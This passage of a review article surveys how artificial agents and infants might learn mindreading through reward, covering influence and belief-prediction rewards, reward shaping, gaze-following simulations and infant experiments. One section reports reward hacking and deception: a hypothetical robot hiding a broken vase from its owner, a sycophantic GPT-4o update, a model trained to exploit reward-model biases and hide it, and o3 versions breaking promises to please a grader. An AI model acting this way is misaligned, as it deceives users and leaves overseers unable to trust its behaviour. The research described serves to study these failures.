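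This looks like level 1 perspective-taking, but an agent that moves only when chasing an apple produces the same signal without representing what anyone sees. Testing whether the agent signals less when its partner can already see the apple could distinguish the two explanations. Jaques and colleagues measured collective reward and coordination, which don't distinguish them.

Their second experiment gave agents symbols to send to one another. In Cleanup, training the messages on influence alone worked best. The listeners chose their actions for task reward, so they had no reason to act on a useless message. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward (correlation 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Jaques and colleagues caution that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that lies to the same listener will lose its influence.

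The third experiment has the most useful control. Each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used these predictions to calculate its own influence on them. A control group learned to make the same predictions but got no reward for influence. Learning to predict helped on its own, and adding the influence reward helped further, at least as measured by the number of apples collected.

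### Rewarding predictions of other agents' beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, aim at mindreading more directly. Their agents learn from labels to form beliefs about the world, such as which of two landmarks is the target. Each agent also predicts the beliefs of the others, and its reward is

r = r_task − (λ/K) Σᵢ CE(Bᵢ, bᵢ)

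where K is the number of agents, bᵢ is what agent i believes, Bᵢ is the prediction of it, and CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of error. If a partner is sure that the left landmark is the target and the agent gives this belief a probability of 80%, the error is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At 50% it is 0.69.

The designers had access to every agent's beliefs during training, so they could have used those beliefs as labels. They chose a reward instead because it also gives an agent a reason to seek situations where the others' beliefs are easy to predict, for example by watching them or communicating with them. If beliefs are probabilities, though, even a perfect prediction has an error of 0.69 when a partner is truly undecided. An agent can therefore earn more by making its partners certain, even of something false, than by understanding their doubts.

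In the test game, a team of "good" agents tries to stay near a target landmark without letting an adversary work out which one it is. The good agents get some information about their distance from the target, while the adversary has to infer the target from their behaviour.

| Who gets the belief-prediction reward | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no training on beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
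| Nobody, but all agents learn their own beliefs from labels | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the extra reward did better against its opponent. With only five runs, the good agents' gain from 2.21 to 2.76 could be chance, but the adversary's loss when it faced them is probably too large to be chance. Oguntola and colleagues report these scores and describe the agents' strategies, but give no figure for how accurately the agents predicted one another's beliefs, or for how the agents did when a belief was false, although the prediction error is calculated throughout training.

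*ELIGN* (2022) instead rewards an agent for behaving as its neighbours expect. The agent estimates each neighbour's expectations by running its own predictor on the part of the scene that they can both see. The designers thus built some level 1 perspective-taking into the reward, rather than having the agent learn it.

Doyle and colleagues concluded from their experiment with a caregiver that curiosity can produce social interaction without any social reward. Their results support this, but the balls may have been much of the attraction. The learner rewarded for novelty started hide-and-seek, the only game without a ball, in 15% of episodes, compared with 30% for a learner acting at random. Doyle and colleagues scored the learners on predicting the positions and movements of bodies and balls, and a learner can predict much of the caregiver's behaviour from rules like "she rolls the ball when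 I look at her". Their world would be a good place to test a social reward. One group of learners could be rewarded each time the caregiver responds, then compared with a group that has only curiosity.

### When an added reward changes the task

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to walk along a path to a goal. Nearly everyone rewarded the dog for steps along the path as well as for arriving. Some of the dogs ran on standard reinforcement learning, and these learned to turn back and walk the same stretch again for more reward, which the trainers kept giving.

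In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a form of extra reward that rules out such loops, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Suppose that the dog's potential is the number of steps it has advanced along the path, and ignore discounting. Each step forward then earns 1 and each step back costs 1, so a round trip earns nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

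γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the potential is always 0 at the end of an episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't change its starting state. Whatever behaviour was best before is still best, though the agent may find it sooner.

In the food contest, a fixed reward of 20 points per step for watching the rival made staring worth more than eating. Assigning a potential of 20 to states where the rival is in view avoids this. The agent gets about 20 points when it turns towards the rival and loses 20 when it turns away, so it gains nothing by staring.

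This safety also limits what shaping can do. If a behaviour rule is the best way to earn the task reward, it remains the best way after shaping. Shaping can help an agent discover mindreading when the task needs it, but cannot make mindreading worthwhile otherwise. The influence reward, by contrast, depends on how the partner reacts to an action, and it changes what the agent is trying to do. Jaques and colleagues had to tune its weight against the task reward, and increased the weight gradually during training.

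### Feedback as communication

Ho and colleagues also conclude from the virtual dog that people kept rewarding it in the same way because they were telling it that it was on the right path and expected it to understand. In this view, the problem was that the dog treated their praise as a reward to collect.

In one example from Ho and colleagues, a toddler called Maria struggles to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then leaves the room, and Maria carries on until she succeeds. A learner working for the smiles should give up once they stop, but Maria has taken them as information that her efforts will succeed. Ho and colleagues think that children can also adopt an adult's rewards, so a girl whose father enjoys avocados may come to enjoy them herself, with or without his praise.

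The difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a dog's owner wants it to go either to the door or to the mat, and the dog thinks both equally likely. It steps towards the door and hears "good dog". If an owner who wants it at the door would say this 90% of the time, and one who wants it on the mat 10%, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the owner wants it at the door is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

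The dog can now walk straight to the door without praise for each step, and has no reason to turn back. *Learning from other minds* (2021), a self-described "optimistic critique" of reinforcement learning models of social learning, argues more generally that these models treat social information as a simple cue that predicts reward. People, however, can draw flexible conclusions from a single observation because they have a model of how mental states cause actions.

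This account explains well why human feedback works on humans, but it raises a problem for using feedback to teach mindreading, because the learner already needs some mindreading to interpret the feedback. The dog in the example can interpret it because someone has given the dog two goals to choose between. An agent might start with a similar short list of goals and learn about perception and belief later. For example, to predict whether her father will praise her for sharing, a child has to consider whether he saw her do it.

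Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives reward a larger role. He proposes that human social instincts are specific reward functions built into the brain, comparable to hunger, and that they can create new desires. For example, a boy may copy how his sister opens the biscuit tin because he already wants a biscuit, but he may also start wanting to listen to her favourite band because he admires her. On this view, designers can't expect an agent without these social rewards to pick up the same motives just by growing up among people.

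Ho and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also think that learners acquire new rewards from people they trust. But a reward for being admired is hard for a designer to specify because it has to depend on someone else's state of mind, whereas hunger can depend on signals from the body. A smile detector is a simple substitute, but a photograph of a smile will trigger it. A better detector would need to do some mindreading itself.

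### Learning to please the judge

An approval reward gives an agent a reason to mindread, but mainly to read the mind of whoever is judging it. Suppose a household robot earns points whenever its owner is pleased, and it breaks a vase while she is out. If it can work out that she won't be upset unless she finds the pieces, it can protect its reward by hiding them, whereas a robot that was worse at mindreading would leave them on the floor.

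Language models already have a milder version of this problem called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Researchers have also produced the problem on purpose to study it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges during training, and to conceal that it does so. It replicates an earlier model that also exploited five biases its makers had held out of training. This suggests that the earlier model had learned something general about getting high scores from its reward model, not just how to exploit each bias separately.

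In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe behavior in OpenAI's o3 that nobody set out to produce. They studied versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, without safety training. The judge was a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. The researchers trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

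| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar result for a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify reports. As training went on, the models also increasingly followed the grader over users or developers when choosing a coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. The differences are more reliable than the percentages, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version, both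 sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level.

The experiment is relevant to mindreading even though the grader has no mind. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that represents what its grader rewards from one that has only learned to take actions that score well. This is close to the distinction between mindreading and following a behaviour rule, which their method could also test. A researcher could train two copies of a language-model agent on opposite facts about a partner, such as whether he thinks the keys are in the hall or the kitchen, and then put both copies in identical scenes. If the copies predict that he will look in different places, they are using what they learned about his belief, since the visible cues are the same.

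The most direct way to check an agent with an approval reward is to vary what the judge can see. The household robot should behave the same whether its owner is in the room, behind a curtain or out of the house. Basing the reward on what she finds out later, rather than her first impression, would also give the robot less to gain from hiding the vase. But Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising the bad behaviour may not remove the motive. While the grader is watching, a model whose goal is to please it and one whose goal is to do the right thing can behave identically, so both receive the same reward.

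## Teaching gaze following and joint attention

An agent that works for approval learns mainly about the person judging it. But an agent can also take an interest in other people's gaze because people tend to look at things worth seeing. If a father glances at the door, someone may be coming in. An infant who looks there too is rewarded by seeing the visitor, even if the father doesn't praise the infant or notice.

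Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum proposed in the 1990s that infants learn to follow gaze in this way. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues simulated the idea in *Gaze following* (2006) to test whether four ordinary ingredients are enough: a liking for faces and other interesting sights, habituation (losing interest in what one has been looking at), learning from reward, and a caregiver who tends to look at interesting things.

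### A simulated infant and caregiver

The simulated infant and caregiver face each other, with 10 regions of space around them. One region at a time contains a target, such as a toy or another person. The target stays there for at least four time steps of about a quarter of a second each, and then has a 50% chance at each step of jumping to another region. When it jumps, the caregiver looks at the new region 75% of the time and somewhere else 25% of the time. The caregiver does not react to the infant.

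The infant learns as follows:

1. Looking at the caregiver's face earns a reward of 1, which shrinks as the infant habituates. The fraction that remains is h(t) = h(0)e^(−βt), where β is the speed of habituation. With β at 1, a fresh face is worth 37% of its full reward after one unit of time and 14% after two. Its value recovers while the infant looks elsewhere.
2. One part of the infant's learning system decides when to look away. It knows how long the infant has been looking at the same place and how much reward the infant is still getting.
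3. Another part decides where to look next. Its only input is the direction of the caregiver's head, which it has only while the infant is looking at the caregiver.
4. The infant gets 1 for finding a fresh target and 0 for an empty region, and adjusts its expectations by the reward prediction error.

Suppose the caregiver has turned to region 7. The target is there with a probability of about 0.75, and the other nine regions share the remaining 0.25 equally, or about 0.028 each. Region 7 is therefore about 27 times as likely to contain the target as any other region.

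At the start, the infant does not know that the caregiver's head direction predicts where a reward will be, and it chooses where to look partly at random. It first learns to keep shifting its gaze and to return to the caregiver after looking elsewhere, because the caregiver's face is always rewarding. It learns to follow gaze last, because it has to look at the caregiver often before it can discover which region is rewarding for each head direction.

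Habituation mostly affects how fast the infant learns to follow gaze. An infant that never tired of the caregiver's face would do best to stare at it forever, and Triesch and colleagues found that such an infant learned very slowly, through its occasional random glances. The caregiver's reliability matters more. When the caregiver looked at the target only 25% of the time, following gaze was still three times as likely to find the target as trying another region (0.25 against 0.08), but the infant hardly learned to do it. The reliability parameter also represents how well the infant can tell one head direction from another, since misreading a reliable caregiver has the same effect as correctly reading an unreliable one, so a robot with poor eyesight would also have trouble learning to follow gaze.

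The infant learns a table that links each head direction to a region. This is purely a behaviour rule, and the infant could have learned it equally well from a motorised cardboard head. Triesch and colleagues argue that infants can begin to follow gaze without understanding that the caregiver perceives anything, and that this understanding comes later.

### Too little interest in faces, and too much

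In the simulation, researchers can also change only the reward for faces, which they cannot do in studies of autism. Triesch and colleagues made faces unpleasant in one version, to imitate the aversion to eye contact that some autistic people report. In another, they made faces far more rewarding than anything else, to imitate Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that often causes a strong attraction to faces. The times in the table are averages over the whole learning period.

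| Simulated infant | Reward for the face | Reward for the target | Time on the face | Time on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 49% | 14% |
| Autism-like | −1 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| Williams-like | 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 5% |

The autism-like infant almost never followed gaze and found the target mostly by chance. On the rare occasions when it looked at the caregiver, however, it slowly became more likely to look where the caregiver was looking. It was learning what the head directions meant but seldom used this knowledge, because it had to look at an unpleasant face first. Triesch and colleagues connect this with a finding that autistic children can follow gaze when asked, though they may rarely do it spontaneously.

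This fits the social motivation theory of autism. However, Triesch and colleagues also ran the simulation with the rewards unchanged and a delay of one to three steps before each gaze shift, since many autistic people are slow to shift attention. This also slowed or prevented learning, because the target had often moved by the time the infant looked. The simulation shows that either cause would be enough, but not which one operates in children.

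The Williams-like result is more surprising, since this infant spent half its time looking at the caregiver and had every opportunity to learn. The explanation lies in how the infant chooses. It picks each option with a probability proportional to

e^(Q/τ)

where Q is the option's expected value as a fraction of the best option's value, and τ, here 0.095, sets how random the choice is. For a rough calculation, count only the next look and a return to the face afterwards, discounted by 0.8. For the default infant, following the caregiver's gaze is worth 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55, and looking at some other region is worth 0.03 + 0.8 = 0.83. The formula makes following about 130 times as likely as looking at that region. For the Williams-like infant the values are 0.375 + 4 = 4.38 and 0.01 + 4 = 4.01, and following is only about 2.4 times as likely. The prospect of getting back to the face swamps the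 difference between a good look and a wasted one.

An infant that always took the best option would not have this trouble, so the result depends partly on the rule for choosing. But most learning agents need some randomness to explore, so a designer who adds a reward for looking at people should keep it in proportion to the reward for what people look at.

### Rewarding real infants

If infants learn to follow gaze from reward, an experimenter should be able to teach them. In a 1998 test of this by Corkum and Moore, an experimenter turned towards one of two objects, and about two seconds later that object began to move. In the last phase, it moved only if the infant looked at it. According to *Effects of Reinforcement Learning on Gaze Following of Gaze and Head Direction* (Michel, Kayhan and colleagues, 2021), most infants of six to seven months did not follow the experimenter's gaze at any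 stage, whereas infants from eight months came to follow it during the session.

Corkum and Moore then reversed the arrangement, so that the object on the side opposite the experimenter's gaze moved. Infants of eight to nine months began to look where the experimenter was looking, although they got no reward for it, and did not learn to look at the moving object.

This is awkward for a pure reward account. The regions in the simulation have no spatial arrangement, so a new simulated infant would learn to look away from the caregiver's target as easily as towards it. Real infants must have come to the laboratory with something besides reward learning. Triesch and colleagues suggest that a turning head pulls an infant's eyes in the same direction, and they doubt that Corkum and Moore excluded all the infants who could already follow gaze. Both points are reasonable, but the first implies that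 a bias towards following movement helps learning. An artificial agent could easily have the same bias.

Michel and colleagues tested younger infants, 99 four-month-olds in four experiments, using an eye tracker that could respond to where the infant looked. A woman's face appeared between two cartoon mice and turned towards one of them. Infants had four trials without reward, then eight training trials in which one mouse wiggled if the infant looked at it, then four more without reward. In the first experiment this was the mouse the woman faced, and in the second it was the other one. The third and fourth experiments rewarded infants for following her when she moved only her eyes or only her head.

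The infants as a group did not follow her gaze more after training than before in any of the experiments. The only sign of an effect was in the first experiment, where infants who had set off more wiggles also had larger increases in gaze following (a correlation of 0.61). That is weak evidence, because the infants' own behavior determined how much reward they got. About half of them followed gaze less after training than before.

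The infants may have had little to learn, because they already followed a turning head before training. *When it pays off to take a look* (Michel, Pauen and Hoehl, 2022) therefore replaced the woman with a green block, which four-month-olds do not follow spontaneously. The block had either schematic eyes (black dots on white) or the same markings in reversed colours. Half of the groups could make the mice wiggle. The others saw the block turn for just as long, but their mice never moved. The table shows how much longer, after training, the 74 infants looked at the mouse that the block faced, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they looked at nothing else.

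| | Following made the mouse wiggle | The mice never moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary eyes | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Reversed eyes | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The infants without reward did at least as well as those with it. Perhaps the wiggling mice distracted infants from the block, since infants who could make the mice wiggle looked at the block less during training. The bottom right figure calls for some caution because the researchers excluded 37 of the 53 infants tested in that group, many for lack of usable data. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few rewards teach infants to follow gaze.

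It is weaker evidence about the effect of many rewards, because eight training trials of up to 10 seconds add up to at most 80 seconds. Triesch and colleagues ran their simulated infants for 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of uninterrupted looking, and a real infant gets much more than that before its first birthday.

### A prediction from a robot

An account of learning can also be tested through its side effects. In 2003 Yukie Nagai and colleagues taught a robot to follow gaze. Its camera photographed an experimenter holding up and looking at an object, and a neural network turned the picture into a movement of the robot's head. The training procedure made random changes to the network's connections only if the object did not end up in the centre of the camera's view. The robot learned to follow sideways looks first and looks up or down later, because the pictures of the experimenter's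 face varied more from side to side.

Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) call this social reinforcement in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, but the robot received no smile, answer or other response from a person. It learned from an error signal, the distance between the object and the centre of its view. Its success is therefore evidence for learning from what one finds, and does not show whether a social reward would help.

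Silverstein and colleagues checked whether infants go through the same stages. The infants saw a face with four identical objects around it, one above, one below, one to the left and one to the right. The eyes, but not the head, then moved towards one of the objects. By chance, 25% of the infants' looking at the four objects would have gone to that one. For 12-month-olds, the share was 34% when the object was to the left or right and 18% when it was above or below. For 18-month-olds, it was 34% and 17%. Six-month-olds did not reliably follow the eyes horizontally or vertically.

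The first half of the prediction held up. The second half remains open because no group learned to follow looks up or down, and nothing in the robot work explains why infants did worse than chance at it. The infants could easily move their eyes vertically. When a single object appeared with no face present, they looked at it equally well in all four positions.

Infants were worst at following upward looks. Silverstein and colleagues use this to answer the objection that sideways looks are easier to see because they expose more of the white of the eye, since upward looks should then be easier than downward ones. They suggest that adults look down more often than up when they are with an infant. That would fit a learning account, but also almost any other account in which practice matters, including one in which infants understand a good deal about the people they are watching. Silverstein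 and colleagues accept that showing a simple mechanism is sufficient does not rule out a richer one.

### Gaze as communication

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have proposed such an account, called natural pedagogy. They think humans evolved to teach and to be taught, and that infants take certain signals, above all eye contact and the sing-song speech adults use with babies, to mean that someone is about to tell them something. The infant then follows the person's gaze to find out what the message is about.

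*Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) reviews the evidence on how infants learn to follow gaze. Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an actor's gaze after she made eye contact or used infant-directed speech, but not after an eye-catching animation appeared over her face. Another team obtained the same result in Vanuatu, where parents and infants spend less time face to face.

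Other results suggest that the signals work simply by getting the infant's attention. *Is ostension any more than attention?* reports that infants followed an actor's gaze after eye contact (an effect of 0.94 standard deviations) and almost as strongly after she shivered (0.89), although a shiver communicates nothing in particular. They did not follow her gaze when she did neither. In a larger study, the same group then found that six-month-olds followed gaze even without a signal. But in a study of 10-month-olds, infants followed gaze only after eye contact, which also raised their heart rates.

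Ishikawa and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings with a model in which communication speeds up learning from reward. After each trial the simulated infant updates the value Q that it puts on following gaze:

Q ← Q + αS(RPC − Q)

Here α is the learning rate, R is the reward, P is the probability of getting it, C is the strength of the communicative signal, and S is how alert the infant is. In the version they prefer, a strong signal also raises S. With α at 0.005, R and P at 1, and an infant of average alertness (S = 0.5), a strong signal with eye contact (C = 1.5) raises S to 0.75, and the first trial adds 0.0056 to Q. A weak signal (C = 0.5) does not change S, and the first trial adds 0.00125, so the infant learns 4.5 times as much from the strong signal.

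Once Q has settled, the simulated infants follow gaze about 75% of the time with or without a signal. If infants in different studies had different amounts of experience, this could explain why only some studies find that signals matter. The infants' ages do not fit this explanation very well, though, because those who needed no signal were six months old and some who needed eye contact were ten months old. Ishikawa and colleagues also built the benefit of communication into the model by hand, so the model can show what would follow from such a benefit but is not evidence that infants have it.

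*The Origins of Gaze-Following*, a review, concludes that researchers have yet to agree on how infants start following gaze. Some think that infants begin by attending to people's hands, which Ullman and colleagues' program also used to learn about gaze. A designer can draw on both sides of the debate, for instance by having the partner look at the agent before looking at anything important, and giving those moments extra weight in training.

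### Does the follower know that eyes see?

Beier and Spelke (2012) point out in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze* that gaze-following studies cannot show on their own that infants understand that looking is about the object being looked at. An infant could reliably follow an adult's gaze to a toy without understanding this.

Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) tested 96 infants in *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*. An adult sat between two toys and turned her head towards one of them four times. Her eyes were open for half of the infants, and for the other half she closed them just before turning. An infant who only follows head movements should respond the same way in both cases, while one who knows that people see with their eyes should mostly ignore the turns with closed eyes. On each turn, infants scored +1 for looking first at the toy she turned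 towards and −1 for looking first at the other toy, so totals could range from −4 to +4.

Ten-month-olds averaged 1.06 when her eyes were open and 0.06 when they were closed, and 11-month-olds averaged 0.88 and −0.06. Nine-month-olds did not distinguish between the two conditions. Of the 16 tested, 12 looked at the correct toy at least once when her eyes were open, and 10 of 16 did when they were closed. Infants spent about the same proportion of the time looking at her face in both conditions, so the older infants were not just puzzled by the closed eyes.

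Brooks and Meltzoff conclude that infants begin to understand looking in a new way between 9 and 11 months. The evidence for this change is a little weaker than the evidence that older infants care about the eyes, because the difference between the age groups did not reach the usual level of significance. Infants could also simply be learning that head direction doesn't predict where the target is when a person's eyes are closed. Triesch's simulated infant would pass the test if it could tell open eyes from closed ones and had a few more entries in its table. It would learn that when a person turns their head with closed eyes, the target is equally likely to be in any of the 10 regions, and it would stop following those turns.

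Ruling that out requires a case where the visible cues have never been paired with success or failure. Letting infants experience a blindfold themselves before they see someone else wear one comes closer to such a case.

### Joint attention and later mindreading

Researchers often use "joint attention" for two different situations. In the loose sense, two people attend to the same thing, as when two strangers at a bus stop are both watching a dog. In the stricter sense, each also knows that the other is attending to it, as when one stranger then catches the other's eye and grins. Triesch and colleagues use the term loosely and note that others, including Michael Tomasello, distinguish the stricter sense.

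According to Tomasello's *Joint attention as social cognition*, infants begin to follow and direct adults' attention to things shortly before their first birthday. In their second year, around the time they start to learn words, they take part in longer periods of joint attention. Tomasello has also argued that following, directing and sharing attention all express the same underlying understanding that other people have intentions. Brune and Woodward point out that this argument relies on rich interpretations of what infants do. A baby who looks from a toy to her mother and back may be checking whether her mother is looking at the toy, or she may find both of them interesting.

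*Who Leads and Who Follows* (Perapoch Amadó, 2025) found that in free play, older infants were better at both leading and following their mothers' attention, and that they and their mothers shared the initiation of joint attention more evenly.

If joint attention helps children learn to mindread, those who are good at it early should be better mindreaders later. *Do the eyes have it* (Cetincelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) lists a study by Tony Charman and colleagues in which children who looked back and forth more between an adult and a toy at about 20 months did better on mindreading tests at 44 months. The study had only 13 children. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a small study that reports a link will almost always report a large one. A correlation of 0.6 in 13 children would be compatible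 with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.87.

In a longer study by Brooks and Meltzoff, infants who followed gaze more at 10½ months used more words for mental states at two and a half, a link that *Do the Eyes Have It?* also reports. Children who used more of these words did better on mindreading tests at four and a half. Both links remained after Brooks and Meltzoff controlled for general language ability, the mother's education and attention to things other than people. This suggests that gaze following improves mindreading partly by helping children learn to talk about minds. But an effect through both links is weaker than either link alone. If each had a strength of 0.4, the effect would have a strength of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and gaze following would account for less than 3% of the differences in mindreading through this route.

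Not all early social skills predict later mindreading. In the first experiment of *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020), children's performance on looking-time tests of intention and false belief at 14 and 18 months was not linked to their performance on false-belief tests at four or five years. Given the problems with looking-time tests, this may reflect poor measurement.

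A bigger problem is that parents can affect both gaze following and later mindreading. *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following* reports on 118 infants, who followed gaze more at six months if they were securely attached to their mothers, and more at ten months if their mothers had fewer symptoms of depression after the birth. A mother who is well and attentive may also talk more about what people think and feel. Her child could then become good at both gaze following and mindreading even if neither ability contributed to the other. Controlling for the mother's education does not rule this out. Ruling it out would take an experiment that trains some infants in joint attention and tests them years later, or a much quicker experiment with artificial agents.

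### Gaze and attention in machines

In 2021 Dennis Lee, Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents directly for joint attention in the loose sense. Each agent's network had an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the scene than to others. The added reward was larger when the agents' weights were more alike:

r = r_task − λD(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are two agents' maps of attention and D measures the difference between them. Agents with this reward did better at difficult coordination tasks. They also learned more from experts in their surroundings, even on tasks that one agent could do alone.

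Lee and colleagues attribute the first result to easier exploration. Suppose two agents score only if they both grab the correct one of 10 objects at the same time. If each chooses at random, they will succeed once in 100 attempts on average. If they always choose the same object as each other, they will succeed once in 10. The second result has a similar explanation, since an agent that attends to whatever an expert attends to will notice the key and the door sooner.

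These gains in coordination and imitation are not evidence of mindreading. The training procedure compared the agents' attention using data from inside their networks, so no agent had to infer from another's behavior what it was attending to. Two agents can also earn the reward by both attending to whatever is brightest. A researcher could test whether they had learned to read each other by pairing them with a partner they had not trained with, one that attends to something dull, and checking whether they attend to it too.

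Grgur Kovač and colleagues test for this kind of generalisation in the SocialAI School, a set of small grid worlds that draws on Tomasello's account of development. In one experiment, reinforcement learning agents learned to use a partner's pointing in several kinds of scene, for example to choose the right box or lever, but failed to use it in a kind of scene they had not trained on. The agents had apparently learned a separate rule for each kind of object, whereas a child who understands pointing does not need to relearn it for each new kind of object.

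Models trained on far more varied data have had trouble with gaze too. In 2025 Zory Zhang and colleagues tested 111 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on photographs of a person looking at one of several objects. When asked which object the person was looking at, 94 did no better than guessing, while human participants were nearly always right. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current ones can do. It does suggest that the models learned about gaze slowly from pictures and text alone, perhaps because captions rarely mention where people are looking. Labels for gaze direction would supply the missing information directly.

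Gaze following could contribute more to mindreading if the training world included objects that block sight. For example, a curtain added to Triesch's simulation could hide one region from the caregiver but not from the infant, in a different place each time. The target would be in the region the caregiver faces about 75% of the time when that region is in plain view, but only about 10% of the time, the chance rate, when the curtain hides it. An infant that received the curtain's position as well as the caregiver's head direction could learn from reward alone to follow gaze as far as the curtain but not past it, which is most of what level 1 perspective-taking requires.

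The designer could then train the network on the food contest, which also depends on line of sight, and count how many episodes it needs to learn the new task. A second network should get identical initial training, except with a mechanical pointer in place of the caregiver. The pointer should also stop being informative whenever a curtain is in its way. If both networks learn the food contest equally fast, the benefit came from practice with lines and barriers, and it made no difference that the caregiver was an agent.

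## Learning from other agents' observed goals

An agent's gaze can hint at its goal, and the action that follows usually confirms what the goal was. For example, a man who looks at a kettle may be about to pick it up, and a learner can find out by continuing to watch. Infants start to interpret actions in terms of goals during their first year, and a machine can get the same evidence from recordings of agents acting.

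### What infants expect of a hand

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment, Amanda Woodward's from 1998, and its successors. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though this was the movement they had seen before. They apparently took the ball to be the goal.

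*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) reports that five-month-olds did not form the same expectation about a mechanical claw. A claw touching a bear is just as new a sight as a hand touching one, so it seems unlikely that infants stare at the hand only because the sight is new.

In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over an obstacle to get to a big circle. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants were more surprised if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. If they had been reacting to novelty, the straight path would have surprised them more, because they had already seen the jump. Infants who had seen the circle take needless detours from the start had no expectation, so infants seem to need some evidence that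 an agent moves sensibly.

Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds can also judge how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes. The infants watched a cartoon character clear bigger obstacles for one target than for another. They then looked longer if the character chose the target it had worked less hard for.

These are looking-time results, and Ganglmayer's study of anticipatory looking did not find the same expectation about swapped objects. An infant's expectation may be strong enough to make the wrong outcome surprising but too weak or too slow to guide where the infant looks beforehand.

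### How an ending labels the movement before it

Suppose that the man walks ten steps across the kitchen and picks up the kettle. At the first step, the learner cannot know where he is going. Once he has the kettle, it can go back and label all ten steps "on the way to the kettle". If pₜ is the probability that the learner gave to the kettle at step t, its error for the whole trip is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₁₀)

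The learner has to recognise the goal early to keep the total small, and a robot must do the same to fetch a cup before a person asks for it. Nobody has to write the labels, and the learner, unlike the agent in the food contest, can get them without acting or receiving a reward.

The learner needs some way to tell when an action has finished and which change was its result. Ullman and colleagues' detector, which responds when something moving changes something still, would work when people pick up objects. It would miss actions that don't change an object, such as crossing a room to look out of the window.

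Infants' eye movements suggest that endings help them too. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) collected studies of the age at which infants first look at an object before the actor reaches it. These ages are approximate.

| Actor | Grasps the object and lifts it | Only grasps it |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand | 7 months | 11 months |
| Mechanical claw | 11 months | 18 months |

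Their model of this development, CAPRI², watches an actor and an object and interprets what happens as one of four events: stillness, random movement, reaching or transporting. Neural networks predict how each event starts, continues and ends. The model sees whatever it looks at far more precisely than everything else, and it chooses where to look so as to reduce its uncertainty about the current event and the next change of event. During a reach, the next change is the grasp at the object. Once the model recognises a reach, it therefore looks at the object before the grasp, without any reward for doing so.

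The model also estimates how likely the actor is to be an agent, starting from its appearance. At first it tends to classify an approaching claw's behaviour as random movement or stillness. If the claw then lifts the object, an agent better explains the sequence. The lift in effect labels the earlier movement, so the model raises its estimate after the trial and identifies the next reach sooner.

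Over 30 rounds of training, the model began to predict goals earlier for hands than for claws, and earlier when it saw the object lifted. This pattern is more convincing than the match with infants' ages, because Theuer and colleagues chose which rounds to compare with which ages (rounds 2, 4, 13 and 26 with 6, 7.5, 11 and 18 months). However, they also made the actors more varied as training went on, which partly explains why the model predicted the claws' goals later. During training they told the model which event it was watching, so unlike infants, it did not have to learn what a reach is.

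### Working backwards from actions to goals

A learner does not have to wait for the ending if it can judge how sensible the movement so far would be for each possible goal. This is called inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that achieve it, and inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to go the other way:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the learner sees any actions.

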